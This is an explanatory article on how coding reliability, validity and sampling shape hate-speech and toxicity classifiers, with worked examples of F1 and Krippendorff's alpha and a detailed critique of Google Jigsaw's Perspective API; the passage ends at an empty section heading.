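# Validity, reliability and sampling in the labelled data behind automated content moderation

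## How coded texts become a classifier, and what content analysis asks of them

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and videos an online platform leaves up, hides or removes. Large platforms receive more text than their staff could read, so they rely on classifiers, programs that take in a text and return a label such as "hateful" or "toxic", or a score for how likely the label is to apply. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting example texts, having people (and now language models too) sort each one into a category, and fitting a model to sort new texts the same way. What the classifier labels as hate speech therefore depends on how the examples were sorted.

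Social scientists used content analysis to sort texts into categories for decades before anyone trained a classifier on the results. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who helped shape the method, described it in *Validity in Content Analysis* (1980) as a set of replicable and valid methods for drawing inferences from communications to their context. "Replicable" means that the coding should be reliable, so that repeated or independent coding gives the same labels. "Valid" means that the labels capture the category they are supposed to capture. Content analysts also try to sample texts that represent the ones they want to draw conclusions about. The person or language model that assigns the labels is called a coder in content analysis and an annotator in machine-learning papers.

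### One post on its way to a test score

In an invented example, a reader comments "Send the lot of them back" under a local newspaper's story about a hostel for asylum seekers. It takes some months and many decisions before that comment is a row in a dataset, labelled 1 for hate speech, and a classifier is scored as correct for predicting the 1.

Nobody codes every post on a platform, so the team draws a sample. Hateful posts have a low prevalence, meaning they are a small share of all posts, so a random sample would require a lot of coding to find a few of them. Many teams therefore search for slurs and other keywords, or start from posts that users have reported. This produces an enriched sample, which has a higher share of hateful posts than the platform does. The hostel post contains no slur, and a keyword search would miss it. A high test score on an enriched sample carries over to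 the platform only if the sampled posts resemble the rest, which the team cannot check from the sample alone.

The team also decides how much context a coder sees. Without the newspaper story, "them" could refer to objects rather than people. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Six had found it hard to choose the unit of coding, such as the sentence or the paragraph. Published papers rarely discuss such choices.

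Coders apply the written definitions and rules in a codebook. Suppose it defines hate speech as an attack on people because of their race, religion, nationality or another protected characteristic. Unless the codebook settles these questions with examples, coders must decide for themselves whether a demand that people leave the country is an attack and whether asylum seekers fall under nationality. They apply the rules on a screen with a question, a layout and a set of answer buttons. The rules and the screen together form the annotation instrument. A test score is evidence about hate speech as defined only if this instrument leads coders to label the category that the definition describes.

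Suppose three coders read a post and two mark it hateful. Under a majority rule, the post enters the dataset as hateful. That becomes its reference label (also called a gold label in machine learning), which counts as the correct answer when anyone scores a classifier. Scoring against this label assumes that the majority was right.

The team sets aside part of the coded sample, often around a third, and fits the model on the rest. Fitting means adjusting the model's weights until its output matches the reference labels as closely as possible. The model can learn anything that regularly led the coders to their answers, including a stereotype or a shared misreading of the codebook. The team then runs the model on the held-out posts and counts how many of its labels match the coders'. Those posts are new to the model, but they come from the same sample, and the same coders labelled them using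 the same codebook. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) point out in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* that a flawed coded sample can produce a high score without any validity behind it, because the flaw is in both the training data and the test data.

### Counting hits and misses

Summary measures of performance on the held-out test can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose the test contains 1,000 posts, 100 of which have the reference label "hateful".

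| | Reference label: hateful | Reference label: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the classifier and the reference label match, here (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%. A program that never flags anything would reach 90%, because only 100 of the 1,000 posts belong to the category. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for rare categories, and researchers turn to two other figures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category, here 80 / 120 = 0.67. Recall is the share of posts in the category that the classifier flags, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. A platform that removes every flagged post takes down innocent posts when precision is low and leaves hateful ones up when recall is low.

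F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging nearly everything. The formula does not include the 860 posts that the classifier correctly left unflagged.

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on where the developer sets the threshold, the score above which the program flags a post. Average precision doesn't depend on that choice. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold moves from strict to lax. One common way to compute it is to rank all posts by score and, at each hateful post, calculate the share of posts up to and including that one that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of those shares. If a list holds two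 hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4 and the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the prevalence, which in the table would be 0.10, so an average precision of 0.40 is fairly good there but is about what a random ranking would score in a sample where 40% of the posts are hateful. Precision at a fixed threshold also depends on prevalence, and falls as the category gets rarer.

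Every cell of the table depends on the reference labels. The 40 "false alarms" are cases where the classifier and the coders disagree, and the counts don't show which was right.

### Repeatable coding and Krippendorff's alpha

Content analysts start from the rule that different people working independently from the same written instructions should produce the same data, within a tolerable margin of error. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that in a proper test of this, several coders should label a random or nearly random sample of the data in question, and the coders should be ordinary enough for another team to find similar people elsewhere.

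Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a short guide for users of a text-coding program, separates replicability in this sense from stability, where the same coder gives the same labels on a second pass, and from accuracy, where the labels match a trusted standard. (Accuracy here is unrelated to the percentage in the table above.) A match with a trusted standard would be the strongest evidence of the three, but most texts have no such standard, and if they did, there would be little left to code. Analysts therefore test replicability.

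The guide also warns against recruiting close acquaintances as coders, letting coders talk over the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Many teams would take these habits for diligence. They raise agreement, but the resulting figure no longer shows whether strangers with the same codebook could repeat the work. If the three coders of the hostel post discuss it and then all code it as 1, their agreement on it is perfect, but the codebook is no clearer.

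The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two coders match. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it flawed in nearly every respect that matters. Agreement is harder to reach when there are more categories, so percentages from different codebooks are not comparable. The scale also lacks a sensible zero, since coders who work independently will hardly ever disagree on every single text. Krippendorff's alpha repairs this by comparing the disagreement that coders show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

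alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The coefficient is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when their labels have no relation to the texts, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, shows the calculation on two coders, Meg and Owen, who judge ten items. He leaves the meaning of the codes open; let 1 stand for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful". Counted by the pair of codes that each item received, their judgments look like this:

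| | Owen codes 1 (hateful) | Owen codes 0 (not hateful) | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg codes 1 (hateful) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg codes 0 (not hateful) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total items | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The two coders match on six items out of ten, so raw agreement is 60% and observed disagreement is 0.4. Expected disagreement is the chance that two codes drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) will differ. That chance is (14/20 × 6/19) + (6/20 × 14/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, barely above the 0 that indicates chance-level agreement. Krippendorff's shortcut for two coders and two categories gives the same result with 1 − (20 − 1) × 4 / (14 × 6), where 4 is the number of mismatched items.

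Meg and Owen agreed on 60% of the items, but alpha is only 0.095 because five of their six matches are joint 0s, which are likely to occur by chance when 0 is the common answer. They agreed on only one of the five items that either of them called hateful. The gap widens with rarer categories. If two coders each flag five posts in a hundred and never the same one, they agree on 90% of the posts, but alpha is slightly negative (about −0.05).

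Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, which matters for scales that run from "harmless" to "severe". In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally. Hayes and Krippendorff also resampled the codings 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in the 0.76 figure. The 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, and the probability that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95%.

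The 0.80 threshold is a matter of custom. Content analysts usually treat data with an alpha of at least 0.800 as reliable and allow tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. Both figures go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, which proposed the lower one very cautiously, and a 1996 paper by the linguist Jean Carletta made them the convention in computational linguistics. Krippendorff later came to regard 0.800 as a bare minimum. Neither figure is based on a derivation, and Oschatz and colleagues found that the benchmarks in use range from 0.60 to 0.90.

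These conventions were developed for studies in which the coded texts are the end product. Oschatz and colleagues tested whether the conventions also work for training a classifier. Because nobody knows the true category of real texts, they simulated it. In each of 63,000 runs, a fifth of the documents belonged to the target category, five simulated coders judged them with errors of varying size and kind, and a simple statistical model learned from the codings. The team could then compare the F1 that a researcher would observe, on test data coded like the training data, with the F1 against the simulated truth. They found that an alpha of at least 0.8 was desirable for satisfactory predictions.

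The simulation also compared ways to combine several codings into one label. Surprisingly, the strictest rule, which keeps only the documents on which all coders agree, did worst, because it removes borderline cases from both the training data and the test set. When coders shared a bias and alpha was only 0.4, the observed F1 under this rule was on average 0.15 to 0.2 higher than the true F1, and at most 0.5 higher. Using the majority label, or having one coder label each document, led to smaller errors in the safer direction, with observed scores slightly too low. The sizes of these effects depend on the simulation's settings, and real coders may err in ways it left out. But even outside the simulation, a test that contains only easy posts will overstate how well a classifier performs.

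### From a concept to an instrument

"Hate speech" means different things in a criminal code, in a platform's rules and to the platform's users. Harvey and colleagues describe how such a loose concept becomes a label, using a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. A team first defines the concept explicitly, which Adcock and Collier call systematization, and the defined category is called the construct. The team then builds an instrument to capture the construct, which is operationalization, and applies the instrument to texts. Harvey and colleagues add a stage proposed by Hanna Wallach and others, in which the team examines the labels for reliability and validity. They use the definitions in a 2021 article by Abigail Jacobs and Wallach, where reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated and validity is whether it is correct.

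The separation helps in finding a fault. Suppose the classifier clears the hostel post and a moderator objects. The definition may leave out refugees, which would make the construct too narrow for the moderator's purpose, and better coding would not help. Or the definition may cover refugees, but the question on the screen reads "Does this post contain hateful language?", so coders look for bad words. Or a tired coder may have pressed the wrong button, even though the definition and the question are both sound.

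Harvey and colleagues divide the sources of trouble more finely, into five kinds. An error is a failure to follow the instructions. Ambiguity means that the instructions do not contain enough information to decide the case, and impossibility means that the text does not, as with the post whose news story is missing. Subjectivity arises when the answer depends on the coder's own values or beliefs. Identity is the problem when the wrong sort of coder did the work, for example a language model that filled in a survey of human preferences. Retraining or dismissing coders can help with errors but does not fix an ambiguous codebook. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which managers nonetheless treated low agreement as the workers' mistake, rejected their work in bulk and withheld their pay.

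### Kinds of validity

No coefficient measures validity the way alpha measures reliability. *ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023), a framework for checking measures that a computer derives from text, describes validation as gathering evidence about the theory behind the measure, the properties of the model and its output, and the relation of the results to independent information. In an earlier review, Birkenmaier and others found that only 9% of reported validation steps named the type of evidence they belonged to. Naming the type is useful because a dataset that passes on one type of evidence can still fail on another.

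To assess content validity, Jacobs and Wallach, whom Harvey and colleagues quote, ask whether a measurement can "wholly and fully capture the substantive nature" of its concept. A codebook lacks content validity if it defines hate speech as an attack on a protected group but gives coders only a list of slurs to look for, because the list misses attacks without slurs, such as the hostel post.

Krippendorff's typology includes two further kinds of validity that bear on coded texts. Sampling validity is the degree to which the sample represents the texts of interest. A corpus of user-reported posts may represent reported posts very well and still miss abuse in closed groups, where every member approves of it and nobody reports it. Semantic validity is the degree to which the categories match what the texts mean to the people who write and read them. If a woman quotes an insult that a stranger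 shouted at her in a post telling her friends what happened, her friends read the post as a report of abuse. A coder who marks it as hate speech because of its vocabulary has missed that meaning.

Other checks compare the labels with outside information. Convergent validity requires the labels to correlate with other valid labels of the same or a related category. For example, if experienced moderators judge the same posts under a similar definition, the posts labelled hateful in the dataset should mostly be the ones the moderators judge hateful. Harvey and colleagues think that researchers can seldom do this check at present, because datasets rest on different definitions or on no written definition. They cite a review of corpora coded for negation, a far simpler category than hate, in which a third of the corpora came without any guidelines.

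Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that labels should not vary with things unrelated to what they are meant to measure. If a dataset marks nearly every post about immigration as hateful, including a lawyer's explanation of deportation procedure, the label is partly measuring the topic. One way to check for this is to train a model to predict something that the data should not reveal. Geva, Goldberg and Berant, whose work Harvey and colleagues cite, could tell which worker had produced the examples in widely used language-understanding benchmarks from the examples themselves.

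Lastly, predictive validity concerns whether the labels forecast something else that should accompany the construct. If labels for hostile comments are valid, moderators should more often have to close threads that had many comments labelled hostile early on. Some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed held that annotations are valid if an accurate model can be built from them. That test is too lenient when the model only predicts more labels from the same coders, because its accuracy shows that the labels follow a pattern, which labels based on a misunderstanding can also do.

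### Why agreement is not evidence of validity

Agreement between coders is the only one of these checks that teams regularly run and report. It requires few resources, yields a single number, and needs no outside reference label. According to Oschatz and colleagues, content analysts came to rely on it because they cannot measure validity directly, so they infer it from consistent coding. Harvey and colleagues call this inference a mistake. Coders can agree while they all misunderstand the concept, bring the same wrong assumption to it, or read an unclear instruction in the same way.

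Suppose the codebook forbids attacks on people for their nationality, but all its examples contain slurs. Three conscientious coders, working alone, mark the hostel post 0 because it has no slur, and do the same with every similar post in the sample. These labels are all wrong by the codebook's own definition, but the coders agree, so alpha is high and a majority vote changes nothing. The classifier learns to let such posts through, and F1 is also high because the held-out labels contain the same mistake. This is systematic coder error, in which coders make mistakes in the same direction on the same kind of text. Adding more coders who read the examples in the same way would make the data look better without correcting the labels. In the simulation by Oschatz and colleagues, errors that coders shared lowered the true F1 at every level of alpha.

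On the traditional view, agreement is necessary but not sufficient for validity, so low agreement is more informative than high agreement. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues dispute this view in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, calling for a revised notion of reliability that allows for texts with more than one legitimate reading.

Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that high agreement between coders does not imply correct labels, but they aimed for it anyway because outsiders expect it. There were only ten interviewees, all in research roles in North America, so the interviews cannot show how common that attitude is. Published papers do suggest that researchers report a narrow range of reliability checks. A 2025 count by Abercrombie and others, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers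 in the main archive of computational linguistics reported whether coders agreed with themselves on a second pass.

Pursuing agreement can make the labels worse. One interviewee had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as repeated suggestions that a woman had wanted sex. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting one another, and the researchers could not agree whether an exchange counted once or three times. They decided to code longer stretches of text to raise agreement. A suggestion that the jury heard three times in one stretch then counted only once, although the interviewee said that repetition is part of what sways a listener.

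## Perspective API and the definition of toxicity

Perspective API is a free online service that scores how toxic a piece of text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017, when Nieman Lab reported that The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were testing it. A website's comment software sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and researchers came to rely on it to study online abuse and test language models. It will close on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

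### From personal attacks to a toxicity score

Perspective grew out of a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to know how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Labelling them all by hand would have cost too much, so they paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to label 115,737 comments and trained a classifier to label the rest.

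Only 0.9% of the 37,611 comments in a random sample were attacks, too few to train on. The team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the rate in the combined sample to 11.7%, thirteen times that in the random sample. At least ten workers coded each comment. Agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, in line with similar crowdsourced studies but well below the 0.667 that content analysts want for even tentative conclusions.

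The workers answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Wulczyn and colleagues had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the highest agreement. This is reasonable if the wordings all measure the same thing, but it may favour a question that coders can answer from obvious signs such as swear words.

The classifier learned from short runs of characters, which makes it fairly tolerant of misspelled insults. It did best when trained on the share of coders who saw an attack, so a comment with seven votes out of ten counted as 0.7 rather than the 1 that a majority rule would give. The best version ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen non-attack about 97% of the time. Wulczyn and colleagues also split each comment's coders into two groups and checked how well one group's pooled judgment predicted the other's.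 The classifier predicted as well as three pooled coders did, which supports their description of the model as an approximation of the crowdsourcing process.

Jigsaw then applied the method to a broader category, toxicity. The public dataset *Wikipedia Talk Labels* contains over 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers rated as toxic or healthy. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed the rest of the process from Jigsaw's documents and interviews with people on the project. Workers rated comments from Wikipedia and elsewhere on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw converted these ratings into the share of raters who considered each comment toxic, and trained neural networks to predict that share. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6, according to a copy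 of the developer documentation in ModsysML's *Google*.

On this account, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten readers would call the comment toxic, not that the comment is severe. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute even the nine-in-ten reading. They cite early technical documentation in which Jigsaw describes normalising the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose that nine of every ten comments with a score of 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. Now take a website where one comment in a hundred is toxic, and assume that toxic and non-toxic comments each get the same spread of scores as before. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones there by 99 to 1, so for every nine toxic comments with a score of 0.9 there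 are 99 non-toxic ones, and about 8% of comments with that score are toxic (9 / (9 + 99)).

### Rude and off-putting, or either one

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop quote the instructions to coders, which were to mark a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while the coding scheme accepts either.

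In an invented example, two regulars on a football forum have insulted each other's teams every weekend for years. After a defeat, one of them writes, "You're an idiot and your lot deserved to lose." The comment is rude but very unlikely to make the other man leave, since he comes for these exchanges. It therefore isn't toxic under the published definition, which requires both conditions, but it is toxic under the coding scheme, which requires only one. A classifier that learned the scheme perfectly would give the comment a high score, and a user who had read only the published definition would take that score to mean that the comment was driving people off the forum.

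The coding scheme also covers polite comments. A courteous but graphic description of a surgical complication might well make readers leave, which is enough for it to count as toxic on a literal reading of the instructions.

Jigsaw's accounts of the wording contradict each other. At the launch, its president, Jared Cohen, wrote that Perspective compares a comment with those that people had called toxic "or" likely to make someone leave. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, also uses "or" on its website. But *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by people who worked at Jigsaw, describes a rating template with the stricter definition and mentions that earlier studies had used the same template. Perhaps different batches of coders saw different instructions, or perhaps the article gives a shortened version. Jigsaw never documented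 the coding fully enough for outsiders to find out.

Even coders with the stricter wording would have had trouble applying it, because they saw the football comment without the years of banter behind it. They could judge from the words whether it was rude, but they had to guess whether it would make anyone leave the discussion. Coders probably based most of their labels on rudeness under either wording.

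### Whether toxicity drives people away

Jigsaw had reasons for defining toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop, the project began when Jigsaw staff met women whom Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, had tried to silence. The company also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia survey in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment said they participated less in the project where it happened.

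An experiment suggests the opposite. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others (2025), as summarised by Hartmann and colleagues, removed toxic content from people's social media feeds. The users then spent less time on the platforms, consumed less content and saw fewer advertisements, so the toxic posts had been helping to keep them there. Hartmann and colleagues also report observational findings that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter drew larger and deeper reply trees. These findings are weaker evidence, since a heated topic could produce both the hostility and the replies.

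The surveys and the experiment can both be right. The surveys asked people about experiencing or witnessing harassment and whether they kept posting, while the experiment measured how much people used their feeds. A woman may stop posting after a pile-on while onlookers stay to watch, increasing the total time spent on the platform. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Jigsaw's worry about silenced targets, but it does make leaving a poor criterion for defining toxic text, because readers react differently to the same comment. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats something that depends on the reader as if it were a property of the text.

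The published wording also does not specify which reader matters. In a large enough discussion, almost any comment is likely to make at least one person leave. A coder who imagines the target of a comment will answer differently from one who imagines a passer-by.

### Fidelity to the coding scheme

A good test score would not reveal any of this. In their review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found 83 in which researchers evaluated the system, usually by comparing its output with the labels in a benchmark, a standard test set. If those labels are for offensive language or hate speech, the comparison measures how closely Perspective follows that category, not toxicity. If the labels are for toxicity, they usually come from the same coding scheme that produced Perspective's training data. A match then shows that the classifier has learned the scheme, which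 is called fidelity, but not that the scheme captures toxicity as defined.

If the coders and the classifier both mark the football comment as toxic, the evaluation counts the classifier's label as correct, although both are wrong by the published definition. Testing validity would require evidence from outside the coding scheme, such as a record of which comments people had received before they stopped posting.

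Many researchers skipped evaluation and used the score as a measuring instrument. Hartmann and colleagues count 50 papers in which social scientists measured online discussion with it, 29 in which developers used it to filter the text that language models learn from, and 61 in which researchers used it to test language models. (The other 18 papers are critiques of the tool.)

Several influential projects used Perspective scores both to train models and to test them, which Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. Researchers first scored a collection of texts with Perspective and used a threshold, often 0.7, to label each text as toxic or not. They trained a model on those labels, either to detect toxicity or to avoid writing it. They then graded the model with Perspective, either directly or on a benchmark that Perspective had labelled.

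An early version of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a developer uses that version to clean a training corpus and deletes everything above the threshold, this sentence is removed, along with many others in which gay people mention who they are. A language model trained on the remaining text sees few such sentences and writes few. When the developer uses Perspective to grade the model's output, the absence of these sentences improves the grade. The classifier's original mistake has become part of the standard for judging the model, and a second test with the same tool would only repeat it.

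Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how large this effect is. They argue from the designs of published studies and from earlier findings about who gets flagged, including the disproportionate flagging of African American English. This evidence is enough to show that an evaluation of this kind cannot detect errors it shares with the training labels, but not how much worse any particular language model became.

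### Other categories and later versions

Perspective has done badly on categories that sound close to toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais and others (2025) compared its scores on tweets by members of the US Congress with human codings of political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33, so a more careful choice of threshold would not help. A classifier would have that F1 if, for example, only a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it found only a third of the uncivil ones.

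This result is stronger evidence against using the score to measure political incivility than against the classifier itself. A politician can accuse an opponent of treason in a polite sentence, and Jigsaw did not train its model to detect political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues criticise researchers who study hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models but report toxicity scores without mentioning the substitution. Perspective also performs very poorly on hate speech in real-world data, though better than the academic models it was compared with.

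The same problem affects toxicity classifiers in general. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), psychologists coded 470 news and Reddit texts for stigma against people with conditions such as schizophrenia or depression. Models built to detect toxicity, hate speech or negative sentiment captured this stigma poorly. Stigma often takes the form of pity or condescension, and a writer can pity people without insulting them. The benchmark has just 87 stigmatising texts, and its coders agreed only moderately on whether stigma was present, but the mismatch is unsurprising given the definitions.

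Perspective's scores also changed over time. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to label a collection of sentence openings, which researchers give to a language model to see whether it continues them with something toxic. Pozzobon and others (2023) ran the same openings through a later version of the service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, around 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not ask for the old version, and Jigsaw announced updates only in a mailing group, which it said could not cover all of them.

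In Krippendorff's terms this is a failure of stability, and it affected published comparisons. When Pozzobon and others rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, the models' ranking changed. A developer who tested a new model in 2023 and compared its score with one published in 2020 could have seen an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

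After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record, and have asked Jigsaw to publish its model versions and coding guidelines. Some of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use through Detoxify, the most used open alternative, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Users of newer open models such as Llama Guard can write their own definition into a prompt. This makes the construct visible, but two studies that use the same model may be measuring different things.

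### One label name, several definitions

Researchers who build their own corpora face a similar problem, since datasets can use the same label name but define it differently. Fortuna and others (2020) examined several hate-speech datasets and found that even where the category names were very general, different definitions or inconsistent coding could lead to different classifier performance.

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025), in *DEFVERIFY*, made the comparison more systematic by checking the definitions behind six widely used English corpora against a list of aspects, such as which groups can be targets and whether slurs or stereotypes count. For example, the phrase "white men are trash" can count as hate speech under the definitions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and HateXplain, which include attacks on historically dominant groups. Talat and Hovy (2016) and the Dynamically Generated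 Hate Speech Dataset exclude such attacks. Davidson and others (2017) and Founta and others (2018) leave the question open, so their coders had to decide for themselves.

| Corpus | Are target groups listed? | Attacks on dominant groups | Incitement to violence | Stereotypes | Slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy | yes | excluded | included | included | included |
| Davidson and others | no | not stated | included | not stated | not stated |
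| Founta and others | yes | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Measuring Hate Speech | yes | included | included | not stated | not stated |
| Dynamically Generated | yes | excluded | included | included | included |
| HateXplain | yes | included | not stated | not stated | not stated |

"Not stated" is the most common entry in the last four columns. Later users cannot tell from an incomplete definition what the label covers. The coders may still have been consistent, since they may all have filled the gap in the same way.

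Khurana and colleagues then tested whether classifiers learn even the parts of a definition that are stated. They trained two language models on each corpus and tested them on short, obvious sentences, each tagged with the aspects it contains. Because the sentences were so easy, they expected at least 80% accuracy on any aspect that the definition mentions. The models did far worse on these sentences than on each corpus's own test set. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the data without learning the intended aspects. Some of the drop may come from the change of style, because the invented sentences don't look like social media posts, but a model that had learned the definition should still have handled sentences this plain.

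One response is to start again from a single definition. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) argue in *Something Just Like TRuST* that inconsistent definitions of toxicity hamper efforts to stop language models from producing it. They combined and extended earlier datasets under one synthesised definition, giving about 300,000 annotations, of which about 11,000 are high-quality human ones. A common definition makes results easier to compare, but it can't by itself recover distinctions that earlier coders never recorded, so the human recoding matters more than the size of the collection.

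### What Jigsaw tested and recommended

Jigsaw knew about many of Perspective's faults and published some of the evidence. Soon after the launch, outsiders noticed that comments with words like "black" or "gay" got high toxicity scores. Dixon and others at Jigsaw (2018) inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless. A sentence like "I am a [term] person" should be harmless for every term, so any difference in scores comes from the term alone.

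The cause lay in the training data, where people used some of these words mostly to attack the groups in question. Dixon and others addressed this by adding non-toxic texts that contained the words. Suppose that 10% of all training comments are toxic but that a certain term appears in 100 comments, 40 of them toxic. Adding 300 non-toxic texts that contain the term lowers its toxic share to 40 in 400, or 10%. They took these texts from Wikipedia articles, assuming that the site's editors would have removed anything toxic. Rieder and Skop report that this worked well for the selected terms within the tests that Jigsaw had designed, but Jigsaw chose the terms, and the method did not help groups missing from its list.

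Template sentences are also unlike real comments. In 2019 Jigsaw released real news comments in which raters had marked every mention of gender, religion, race and similar characteristics. The release was meant to let researchers measure bias in what a team member, quoted in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, called "a more realistic setting". Jigsaw's *Research* lists a follow-up publication on the limitations of the company's first bias measure.

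These tests measure whether the classifier matches the reference labels equally well for every group, taking the labels as given. Goyal and colleagues examined the labels themselves by having three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. On about 12% of the comments, the average toxicity rating from each of the first two groups differed from the third group's by at least one point on the four-point scale. These differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so comparing only the groups' overall averages would have missed most of the disagreement. Overall, the third group was slightly less likely than the LGBTQ raters to call a comment toxic, and did not differ measurably from the African American raters.

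Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that such openness is rare among commercial providers and makes Perspective look worse than closed competitors whose failures nobody can document.

Jigsaw mainly intended the service to help human moderators choose what to review. On its website, Conversation AI advises against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The developer documentation gives examples. A site with few moderators might publish comments scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher that reads every comment might spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure.

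Jigsaw did not keep strictly to this. In the same documentation, it recommends thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 to social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 to researchers who filter data, which encourages the use of Perspective as a research instrument. In a press release, Jigsaw also presented the gaming platform FACEIT as a success. FACEIT used the toxicity score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator afterwards.

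### Why a useful ranking need not be a measure

Only the order of the scores matters when they are used to sort a moderator's queue. Suppose four comments score 0.95, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, and a moderator has time to read two. If Jigsaw then updates the model in a way that squares every score, the scores become 0.90, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.09, and the moderator still reads the same two comments. But a researcher who counts comments above 0.7 would find three before the update and one after it, and might report that toxicity had fallen by two thirds.

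The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts looks rather like a change of scale. A pure change of scale would have moved openings across the threshold in one direction only, and just 232 moved the other way, against some 10,000 that moved in the main direction. A change of scale can also alter how language models rank against each other. If one model writes a lot of text that scores just above 0.7 and another writes a little that scores 0.95, the first looks worse before the update and better after it.

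Human review also makes mistakes less harmful. A moderator who knows the forum will approve the football comment in a few seconds if Perspective puts it at the top of the queue, but if a researcher counts it as toxic, it stays in the published total.

Even when Perspective's scores are used only to rank comments, the order can be wrong across languages and dialects, and sometimes it was. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. On a site where people write in both languages, a queue sorted by score would put the English insult near the top and the Hindi one near the bottom. Moderators who work down from the top would not discover this error unless they also read a random sample of low-scoring comments.

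## Hate-speech corpora collected by keyword and by author

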